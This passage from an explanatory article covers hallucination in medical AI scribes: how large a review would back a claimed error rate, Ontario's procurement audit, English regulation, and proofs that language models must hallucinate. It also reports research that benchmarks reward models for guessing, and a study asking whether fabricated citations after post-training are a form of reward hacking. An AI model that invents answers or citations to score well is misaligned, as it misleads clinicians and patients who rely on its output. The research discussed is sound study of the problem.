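If the reviewers found one severe hallucination, the company would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 630,000. Even a product that meets the claim could fail a test that requires 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. If its true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, it would have only a 22% chance of passing.

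These numbers assume that reviewners notice every severe hallucination. If they catch only a share s, a clean review of n summaries supports a bound of 3/(s × n). If reviewers caught 55%, as clinicians did in the children's emergency department, the company would need about 545,000 clean summaries. If they caught 15.8%, as junior clinicians did in GPT-4o's medical information, it would need 1.9 million. The company would also have to measure s, for example by planting known errors among the summaries.

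Reviewing this many cases is expensive but feasible. Tortus paid its doctors £5 per note, so having two doctors read each of 300,000 notes would cost £3 million. Hospital summaries would cost more, because a reviewer has to compare each one with a long patient record. The automated audit of three scribes cost about 94 cents per note, and at that rate 300,000 notes would cost roughly $280,000. But that audit rejected doubtful candidate errors, which suits a study meant to report only real errors. To support a near-zero claim, reviewers should instead count a doubtful case as an error until someone resolves it.

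The definition of "severe" can change the result just as much. Tortus's broad category of major hallucinations covered 84 of 12,999 sentences, or about 650 per 100,000. A company that counted only errors likely to kill a patient would get a far lower rate from the same notes. If it counted only errors that remained after clinicians corrected the drafts, the rate would partly measure the clinicians' work.

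Physicians at the University of California, Davis, reported a hallucination that could cause serious harm in 9 of 356 draft notes, or 2.5%. If Pieces meant one per 100,000 summaries and defined severity similarly, its advertised rate was about 2,500 times lower. The products and tasks differ, so this does not disprove the claim, but a rate that much lower needs a published definition and a very large review to support it.

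The software also has to stay the same throughout the review. A year-long review may cover several versions of the model and its instructions, and hundreds of thousands of clean summaries from an old version provide little evidence about the current one. Similarly, if errors cluster at one hospital or in one type of case, 300,000 summaries from a few wards provide less information than 300,000 from everywhere the product is used.

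### How Ontario chose its scribes

The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them, but on far fewer cases. Supply Ontario, its procurement agency, set up a list of approved scribes that doctors and other health professionals can buy. The provincial auditor examined the process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls. Supply Ontario then sent each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the notes.

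Nobody from the province watched the software run. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. A vendor could then have submitted the best result, so the notes may have been better than those a doctor would normally get.

All 20 approved products still made mistakes:

- Nine invented content. Some notes included a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others recorded "no masses found" or anxiety without any basis in the recording.
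- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of them did so in both.

The auditor counts only the nine products in the first group as hallucinating, which gives the widely reported figure of 45%. But a wrong drug name is also an unsupported statement. If both kinds of error count, at least 12 and possibly all 20 of the products hallucinated.

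The 45% is also a share of products, not notes. If each product generated one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 9 and 18 of them (23% to 45%) contained invented content. The auditor took these findings from the evaluators' comments, so errors the evaluators did not write down are missing.

Two recordings are too few to compare individual products. Even if a scribe wrote two perfect notes, its true rate of faulty notes could be as high as 78% (the 95% upper bound). The results are more informative about the 20 products as a group, but every product received the same two consultations, and one of those consultations may have contained an unusually confusing drug name.

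Accuracy hardly affected which products Supply Ontario approved:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved products |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total, including other criteria | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the total, about an eighth as much as a presence in Ontario. A product needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum score for accuracy. The average approved product would have passed with 393 points even if it had scored zero for accuracy.

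The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario declined to change the weights because it considered them appropriate, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases and to consider live demonstrations.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the hallucinations had occurred in testing, not in use by doctors, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the province ran the tests to predict how the products would perform in use, and it approved all 20. More than 5,000 physicians take part in the programme, and nobody has reported harm to a patient, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a wrong drug in a note may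 do harm only months later, and the doctor treating the patient may never trace it to the scribe.

The products may have improved since the tests. Participants in a C.D. Howe Institute (2026) discussion noted that the findings apply to tools available up to the summer of 2025. Ontario would need to repeat the tests to find out whether the tools have improved. It relies on doctors to correct the notes, but the approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into adding this step.

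### Errors and regulation in England

Patients in England have found some of the errors. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England published its findings in July 2026, and the *Guardian* reported on them at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", which left a sign of multiple sclerosis on the patient's record. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

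These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from people who chose to respond. One of those people found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

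The poll does show why patients are an unreliable safeguard. Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check their records for its mistakes.

In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe (32%) said errors occurred often or always, but 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than their standard ones. Most of the scribe users had the same product, Heidi Health, so the survey provides little evidence about others.

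Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English health service and that none is regulated as a medical device. The second claim is too broad. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which classifies scribes by their intended purpose. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests billing and record codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is a medical device.

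Marketing can change whether a product counts as a medical device, even when the software stays the same. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe only summarises consultations but counts as a medical device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies describe them. It also argues that a summary can influence diagnosis and treatment whatever its stated purpose.

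Some companies had already registered their scribes as devices. To join NHS England's list of suppliers, a company had to hold Class I medical device accreditation, according to the *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* notice. The Ontario auditor had praised this approach in May 2026 as a way to reduce inaccuracies, two months before the MHRA confirmed that ordinary scribes were not devices. But Class I is the lowest risk class, and only Class IIa and above require outside certification, so a company could register a scribe without anyone independent having measured its hallucination rate.

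The MHRA recognises hallucination as a known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they resort to warnings, but it sets no maximum rate. The letter that it and NHS England sent to hospitals on the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), sets no maximum either, and makes users responsible for checking the output before they rely on it. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics object that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

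In October, the British government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). In December, however, Fairweather wrote in *Who audits the AI scribe?* (2026) that no one had set a standard for checking what AI scribes write.

A maximum rate would need such a standard, because in the audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the instructions given to reviewers moved the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%. With a fixed standard, a modest limit would be much easier to test than the rate Pieces advertised. If reviewers caught every serious hallucination, about 300 randomly chosen notes without one would support a limit of 1% of notes, and 59 would support a limit of 5%. A regulator could require a test of that size after each major update.

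## The diagonal argument that every model must err

Even a very large test cannot show that a tool will never hallucinate, but a mathematical proof might settle whether such a tool is possible. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its size, design, training data or instructions. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

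### Models and the truth as functions

Xu and colleagues treat a model only as a function, a rule that gives one answer to each question. A question can be any finite piece of text. The function must be computable, meaning that a program can work out each answer in a finite number of steps. All existing language models meet this condition.

A second function, f, gives the only correct answer to each question. A hallucination is any disagreement between the model and f. During training, the model sees questions with their correct answers and can change after every example. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, it agrees with f on every question. Otherwise it fails, because every version of it disagrees with f on at least one question.

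Xu and colleagues then ask whether one training procedure could succeed for every possible f. This is much harder than being right about the actual world. A procedure that correctly learned which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy would also have to succeed in an imaginary world where the safe and dangerous ones were swapped.

### Building a truth that defeats every model

Suppose someone lists all the models under consideration, including every version of each model from every stage of training, and also lists all possible questions. The answers then fill a table that continues forever to the right and downwards. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, its top left corner might look like this:

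| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

The construction sets the correct answers by reversing the models' answers on the diagonal, shown in bold. Models 1 and 2 answer yes to questions 1 and 2, so the correct answer to both is no. Model 3 answers no to question 3, so the correct answer is yes. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least the question with its own number. Adding a better model doesn't help, because the construction then reverses one of its answers too.

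A single wrong answer among infinitely many questions might not matter, so Xu and colleagues extend the result to show that every model makes infinitely many errors. When answers can be any text, they can choose a true answer to question 500 that differs from the answers of all the first 500 models. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 500 is wrong about every question from the 500th onwards.

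The diagonal argument works for any list of models that a program can produce. The versions of a single model during training form such a list, so for every computable model there is a set of correct answers that it fails to match at every stage of training.

Xu and colleagues conclude that "hallucination of LLMs cannot be eliminated in the real world". They expect any model trained only on questions and answers to hallucinate when people use it as a general problem solver. They also argue that a model should not make safety-critical decisions without outside aids, such as a knowledge base or human control. A model can't eliminate the errors by checking its own answers, because it is still a computable function and has its own row in the table.

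The claim has spread to the biomedical literature. The review *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* states that current models "must hallucinate" and cites several proofs.

### What the proof assumes

The proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers, so that every model gets something wrong. Medical facts don't depend on what models answer. Tetracycline would be a poor choice for a pregnant woman whatever any model recommended. The theorem shows only that a given model would be wrong under some possible set of facts, not that it is wrong about tetracycline.

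Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. This is true of some odd questions, but nobody's treatment depends on them. For example, a model that can answer only yes or no will be wrong whatever it answers to "Will your answer to this question be no?"

The same paper also proves that if a program can list all the possible truths, some model can learn whichever one is correct and then make no errors. It can do this by answering according to the first possible truth on the list that fits all the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate listed before the correct one, and from then on the model is always right.

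Real models can fail even at tasks that are easy to learn in theory. Xu and colleagues asked five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, for the fifth character of a text. None passed when the text had 256 characters or more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the scribe audits also found errors on tasks that are easy for a computer. A computer can distinguish Cetraben from cetirizine, so a scribe that confuses them has not reached a limit of computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power.

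Their definition also counts every disagreement with f as a hallucination. Since f allows only one correct output, an accurate note with different wording would count, and so would an omission. Later versions of the theorem allow several acceptable answers, but every model must still err, because whoever constructs the truth can still accept only one.

Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues recognise that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they consider only models that eventually answer something outside their training data. Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that if models are allowed to abstain, the impossibility becomes a limit on how many questions a model can answer. Imamura also points out that such worst-case theorems do not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

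### A tool that summarises one consultation

The diagonal argument requires infinitely many possible questions. If an AI scribe accepts transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens, the number of possible transcripts is enormous but finite. If there were only three yes-or-no questions, a model that memorised its examples would answer every question correctly once it had seen all three. The same is true in principle of any finite number of transcripts, although nobody could collect a correct note for each one the scribe might receive.

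A much simpler program can also avoid unsupported statements by copying the whole transcript into the note. The result is useless as a summary and repeats any mistakes in the transcript. The hard part of a scribe's work is to select, reword and draw conclusions without adding anything false, and the theorem doesn't show that a program must fail at this.

Chatbots that answer medical questions also limit the length of their input, so the same objection applies to them. But their task is harder than a scribe's, because a scribe receives the facts it needs in the transcript, while a chatbot has to get them from its weights or from a search.

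### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. Xu and colleagues construct a different truth for each list of models, but Suzuki and colleagues construct a single truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many questions. No program can compute this truth, because that program would itself be a model that answered every question correctly.

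They then show why infinitely many errors may not matter. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but only about one user in a million asks any of those questions.

Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability of a hallucination on a question drawn at random from those that users ask. They prove that one training procedure can bring this probability below any chosen level above zero, with any chosen confidence short of certainty. It works for every possible truth and every mix of questions, under three conditions:

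- The training questions are independent random draws from the same mix that users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say the result essentially still holds if the most common answer to each question is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To calculate a sufficient number in advance, one also has to know how quickly long questions become rare.

The program in the proof simply memorises. It stores every question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. Since there are only finitely many questions below a given length, a large enough random sample will include all but the rarest. The program then errs only on questions that are very long or very rare.

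This takes far more data than anyone could collect. Suppose users write with 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of their questions have at most 20 characters. By the paper's formula, getting the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence takes about 10³⁴ examples. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the input, and the transcript of a consultation has thousands of characters.

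Even a better procedure cannot avoid this growth in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with too few examples, there is some ground truth and some mix of questions for which the expected hallucination probability is at least 50%. They concede that their result concerns whether suitable data and algorithms exist, "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable".

Suzuki and colleagues do not think real models need so much data, because language has patterns that a model can learn. But proving that a realistic amount is enough would require a mathematical description of those patterns, and they know of no convenient one that real language satisfies.

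Most of the data gives the program more answers rather than preventing false ones. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. If a blank counts as an abstention instead, the memorising program never hallucinates, even after seeing a single example, because it only repeats acceptable answers.

Their reply successfully counters the claims that the diagonal argument explains the hallucinations people encounter or sets a minimum rate for them. It offers much weaker reassurance about medicine, because newly approved drugs change the questions people ask after training has ended, and an average over all questions gives little weight to rare diseases, where a wrong answer may be especially dangerous. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucinations to data compression, where engineers accept methods that fail on very rare inputs, but acknowledge that what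 is acceptable can depend on the field.

### Models that correct other models

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, November 2025) restates the diagonal argument as one of several limits that larger models cannot overcome. Its proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains a slip. To decide which model's answer to reverse at question k, the proof uses the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model's answer is reversed only once. The result still holds, because the construction can instead take the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to each one infinitely often.

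They also use the halting problem, which was not devised to defeat the models. It asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model that always answers got only finitely many cases wrong, a programmer could correct them with a table of answers, and the result would be a program that Turing proved cannot exist. Such a model must therefore get infinitely many cases wrong. This example avoids the objection that the proof chooses the truth last, but clinical tools don't need to solve the halting problem.

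Mohsin and colleagues argue that a second model cannot eliminate hallucinations by correcting the first, because the theorem applies to the second model too. They are right, since a scribe and its checker together form one computable function, which will be wrong about some truth. But the theorem does not show that the checker must miss an invented allergy when it has the transcript, and it sets no limit on how many errors the checker can remove. The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues even describes conditions under which a detector given correctly labelled errors eventually succeeds.

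Mohsin and colleagues also show that a model must get part of the truth wrong if that truth has no pattern and takes more information to describe than the model contains. This matters more for a chatbot that has to store thousands of unrelated facts about rare drugs than for a scribe, which can take the patient's dose from the transcript.

### Escape through an outside oracle

Retrieval might offer a way around the theorem. Xu and colleagues say their result does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth from more than its training examples. Mohsin and colleagues disagree, arguing that retrieval can reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them everywhere.

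*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, supports the possibility that models can escape the diagonal argument, but it first extends the argument to models that choose their words partly at random. It defines the correct answers so that each model's most likely answer to one question is wrong. The model's chance of error on that question is therefore at least the probability of that answer, which is at least one divided by the number of possible answers. This minimum is 50% for a yes-or-no question but less than one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰ for a note of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the theorem is compatible with a scribe that would practically never make a mistake.

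Wang and colleagues then prove that a model with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question, can avoid hallucinations on a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates. They define the truth as whatever the oracle answers, and their model passes on each answer unchanged, so it cannot be wrong. The proof is valid, but it assumes a perfect source and perfect copying, which real retrieval lacks.

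This also explains the disagreement about retrieval. A model, its search software and a fixed collection of documents together make up one larger program. That program has its own row in the table, so the diagonal argument shows that it must err too. The argument does not apply to an oracle, but only because the oracle is not part of any program on the list.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval fell short of an oracle. They asked a small model, Mistral-7B, about invented scientific facts, such as a fictional element that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. With retrieval from documents that contained the facts, it answered about 98.6% of questions correctly. When the researchers introduced noise into 15% of the data, it scored 76.5%. A version also fine-tuned on frequently used facts scored about 96.5% without the noise and 92.3% with it.

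Wang and colleagues recommend giving an AI system in a high-stakes setting only tasks within its computing power. This would exclude the halting problem but permit almost everything a scribe does. Scribes still get doses wrong, even though copying a dose from a transcript takes very little computation.

In medicine, an oracle would need the correct answer to every question a clinician or patient might ask, including those that no trial has settled. It would need accurate facts about each patient, such as whether a recorded allergy is real and what dose the patient actually takes. Its answers would have to change as soon as new evidence showed that a drug was unsafe. It would also have to return the answer itself rather than a document containing it, because a model can make errors in interpreting even the right document.

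Guidelines, package inserts and hospital records do not meet these requirements. Software comes closest when it can copy an entry, such as a procedure code, from a complete and correct list. An accurate transcript is also a nearly complete record of what people said in a consultation, but the scribe still has to turn it into a note.

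## The statistical lower bound and the reward for guessing

The diagonal argument shows that every model would be wrong under some possible set of facts, but it can't show how often a model will be wrong about the actual world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum hallucination rate for one kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala later extended the proof with two of Kalai's new colleagues at OpenAI, and also argued that the usual way of scoring models rewards them for guessing.

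### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no pattern. In their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A medical equivalent might be the date a small hospital first reported a certain side effect. A model that did not see such a fact in training cannot work it out from anything else.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 case reports, each about one side effect, and 200 of the side effects appear in only one report. If the researcher removes a report at random, there is a 20% chance that no other report mentions its side effect. So the chance that the next report will describe a new side effect is also about 20%.

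Pretraining teaches a model to generate each kind of text about as often as people write it. If 20% of the facts in new text are absent from the training data, a model that imitates the text well will also make claims that are absent from the data about 20% of the time. The model has no way to separate the true claims from the false ones, and most of the possible claims are false. For example, if Alexa Wilkins ate at only one restaurant last Tuesday, a claim that names any other restaurant is false. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be hallucinations.

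Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. Their theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. They also describe a calibrated program that hallucinates at about this rate, which proves that the minimum cannot be much higher.

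In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on facts about films. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, from about 0% when none did to about 50% when all did.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples and so worsens its calibration. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end made hallucinations more common, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. These models are far smaller than those in clinical tools, and Miao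 and Kearns warn that repetition may make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. But the experiments show that a developer can trade calibration for fewer hallucinations.

The theorem does not explain every kind of hallucination. The titles of published papers usually appear many times in the training data, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Early chatbots may have done so because their weights could not store that many titles accurately.

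They also know of no clear statistical argument that a model must make unsupported statements when it works from a source document, as an AI scribe does. Software could compare each output with the source and discard any that didn't match. Existing checkers miss some errors, but the theorem doesn't show that these misses are unavoidable.

### From judging statements to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The paper develops the argument of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

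The proof compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the examples are valid statements from the training text, and half are picked at random from all plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test without further training. Its answer is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.

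The theorem links the model's error rate when it generates text (err) to its error rate on the judging test (err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid"):

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements greatly outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text.

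A model asked for the date on which the small hospital first reported the side effect, ignoring the year, has 365 possible answers. With no information, it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the software labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

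The proof deals separately with statements above and below the cut-off:

- Above it, the mistakes on the test are false statements that the model considers likely. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each of these with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much.
- Below it, the mistakes are valid statements that the model considers unlikely. Their share of the test is half their share of the training text. A calibrated model generates statements below the cut-off about as often as they occur in that text, but the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of what it generates. The rest must be false.

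The factor of 2 therefore arises because half the test items are valid and half are false. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* wrongly attributes the factor to mistakes accumulating as a model predicts one word after another, but the proof holds for any way of generating text.

A model can also fail the judging test because it is too crude for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". It sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out an arbitrary date it has never seen.

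### The bound in numbers

The third theorem in the *Nature* paper gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. It treats the training data as N examples, each a question with an answer or an "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

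Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 in 2/min|E| comes from the two valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term accounts for random variation in which examples the training data contain, and δ is again the miscalibration.

Suppose there are 100 million examples, 20% of them are singletons, and every question asks for a date, with 364 wrong answers. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. The minimum error rate is therefore 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. For a perfectly calibrated model, δ is 0, so it would give a wrong answer at least about 18% of the time.

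With fewer examples, the third term grows quickly:

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate if sr = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 − δ |

At this singleton rate, the bound is negative with fewer than about 330,000 examples. A negative bound gives no information, because an error rate can't be below zero. With fewer than about 8,000 examples, the bound is negative even if every question is a singleton. A model with so little data may still hallucinate often, but this theorem can't be used to show it.

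The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, first shows that the singleton rate is a good estimate of how often an answered question in new text will be one whose answer was missing from the training data. The main step then uses the model's training being independent of answers it never saw, so the right answers to those questions can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. On these questions, the model does no better on the judging test than a coin toss, and the first theorem doubles that 50% error rate.

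The supplement also describes a calibrated program that memorises every answer it sees and otherwise guesses or abstains as often as the training text does. In the case with 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18% could not be raised much.

Kalai and colleagues do not measure the singleton rate of any real training data, so the 20% is only an illustration. In medicine, the rate probably varies widely. The maximum dose of paracetamol appears on many web pages, while a detail from a single case report may appear once. The theorem also assumes that right answers are random and independent. Many medical facts do not fit this assumption. For example, drugs of the same type tend to have similar side effects, and a model can learn that pattern.

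### Why later training can escape the bound

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model generates statements above the cut-off too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimises. Training therefore keeps adjusting the weights until little such improvement is left. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation.

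Post-training has a different goal, so it can increase δ. A model that answers "I don't know" to the question about the hospital's report makes no false statement. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1, because the model always generates a response that the text never contains. The lower bound on the error rate then falls below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out any error rate.

This special sense of calibration concerns how often a model generates certain statements. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure is badly calibrated in this sense, but its estimates of whether its answers are right can still be excellent. Reducing hallucinations therefore doesn't require making those estimates worse.

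Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not remove the bound, because the theorem already allows for them. A well-calibrated model learns how often people abstain, but not which questions it should abstain on.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a one-in-365 guess at a date has a higher expected score than abstaining. This also applies to a model with retrieval when its search fails to find the answer.

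*Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten influential benchmarks score answers this way. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini again got slightly more questions right (20.6%, against 16.0%) and far more wrong. But when the prompt said that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test only because it abstained more often.

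OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use evaluation scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. This is plausible, but neither the proof about guessing nor the list of benchmarks shows how much this contributes to hallucinations.

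Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the related idea that post-training rewards models for answers that merely look well sourced. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare the same open models before and after post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the original ones.

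Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but the data did not support it. The post-trained models may simply be better at following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

### A penalty for wrong answers

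The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the threshold t, above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

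Suppose a pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of a drug for a patient with kidney failure, and a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model is 85% sure, answering scores an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points, so it should abstain and leave the pharmacist to look up the dose. If it is 95% sure, answering scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary scoring, it should answer in both cases.

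Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to tell the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain in a clinic. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses can each suit a different purpose, and a single score cannot be fair to both.

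### The test on four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check, a method that reduces hallucinations. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer; otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

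| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check raised every model's score when the scoring included a stated penalty of 1.

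The paper also scored the answers with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which the models did not know about. With the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. This score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so wrong answers must have fallen from about 44% of questions to about 14%. The check therefore removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost.

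These figures also show that the penalty would have favoured the check even if nobody had told the models about it. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

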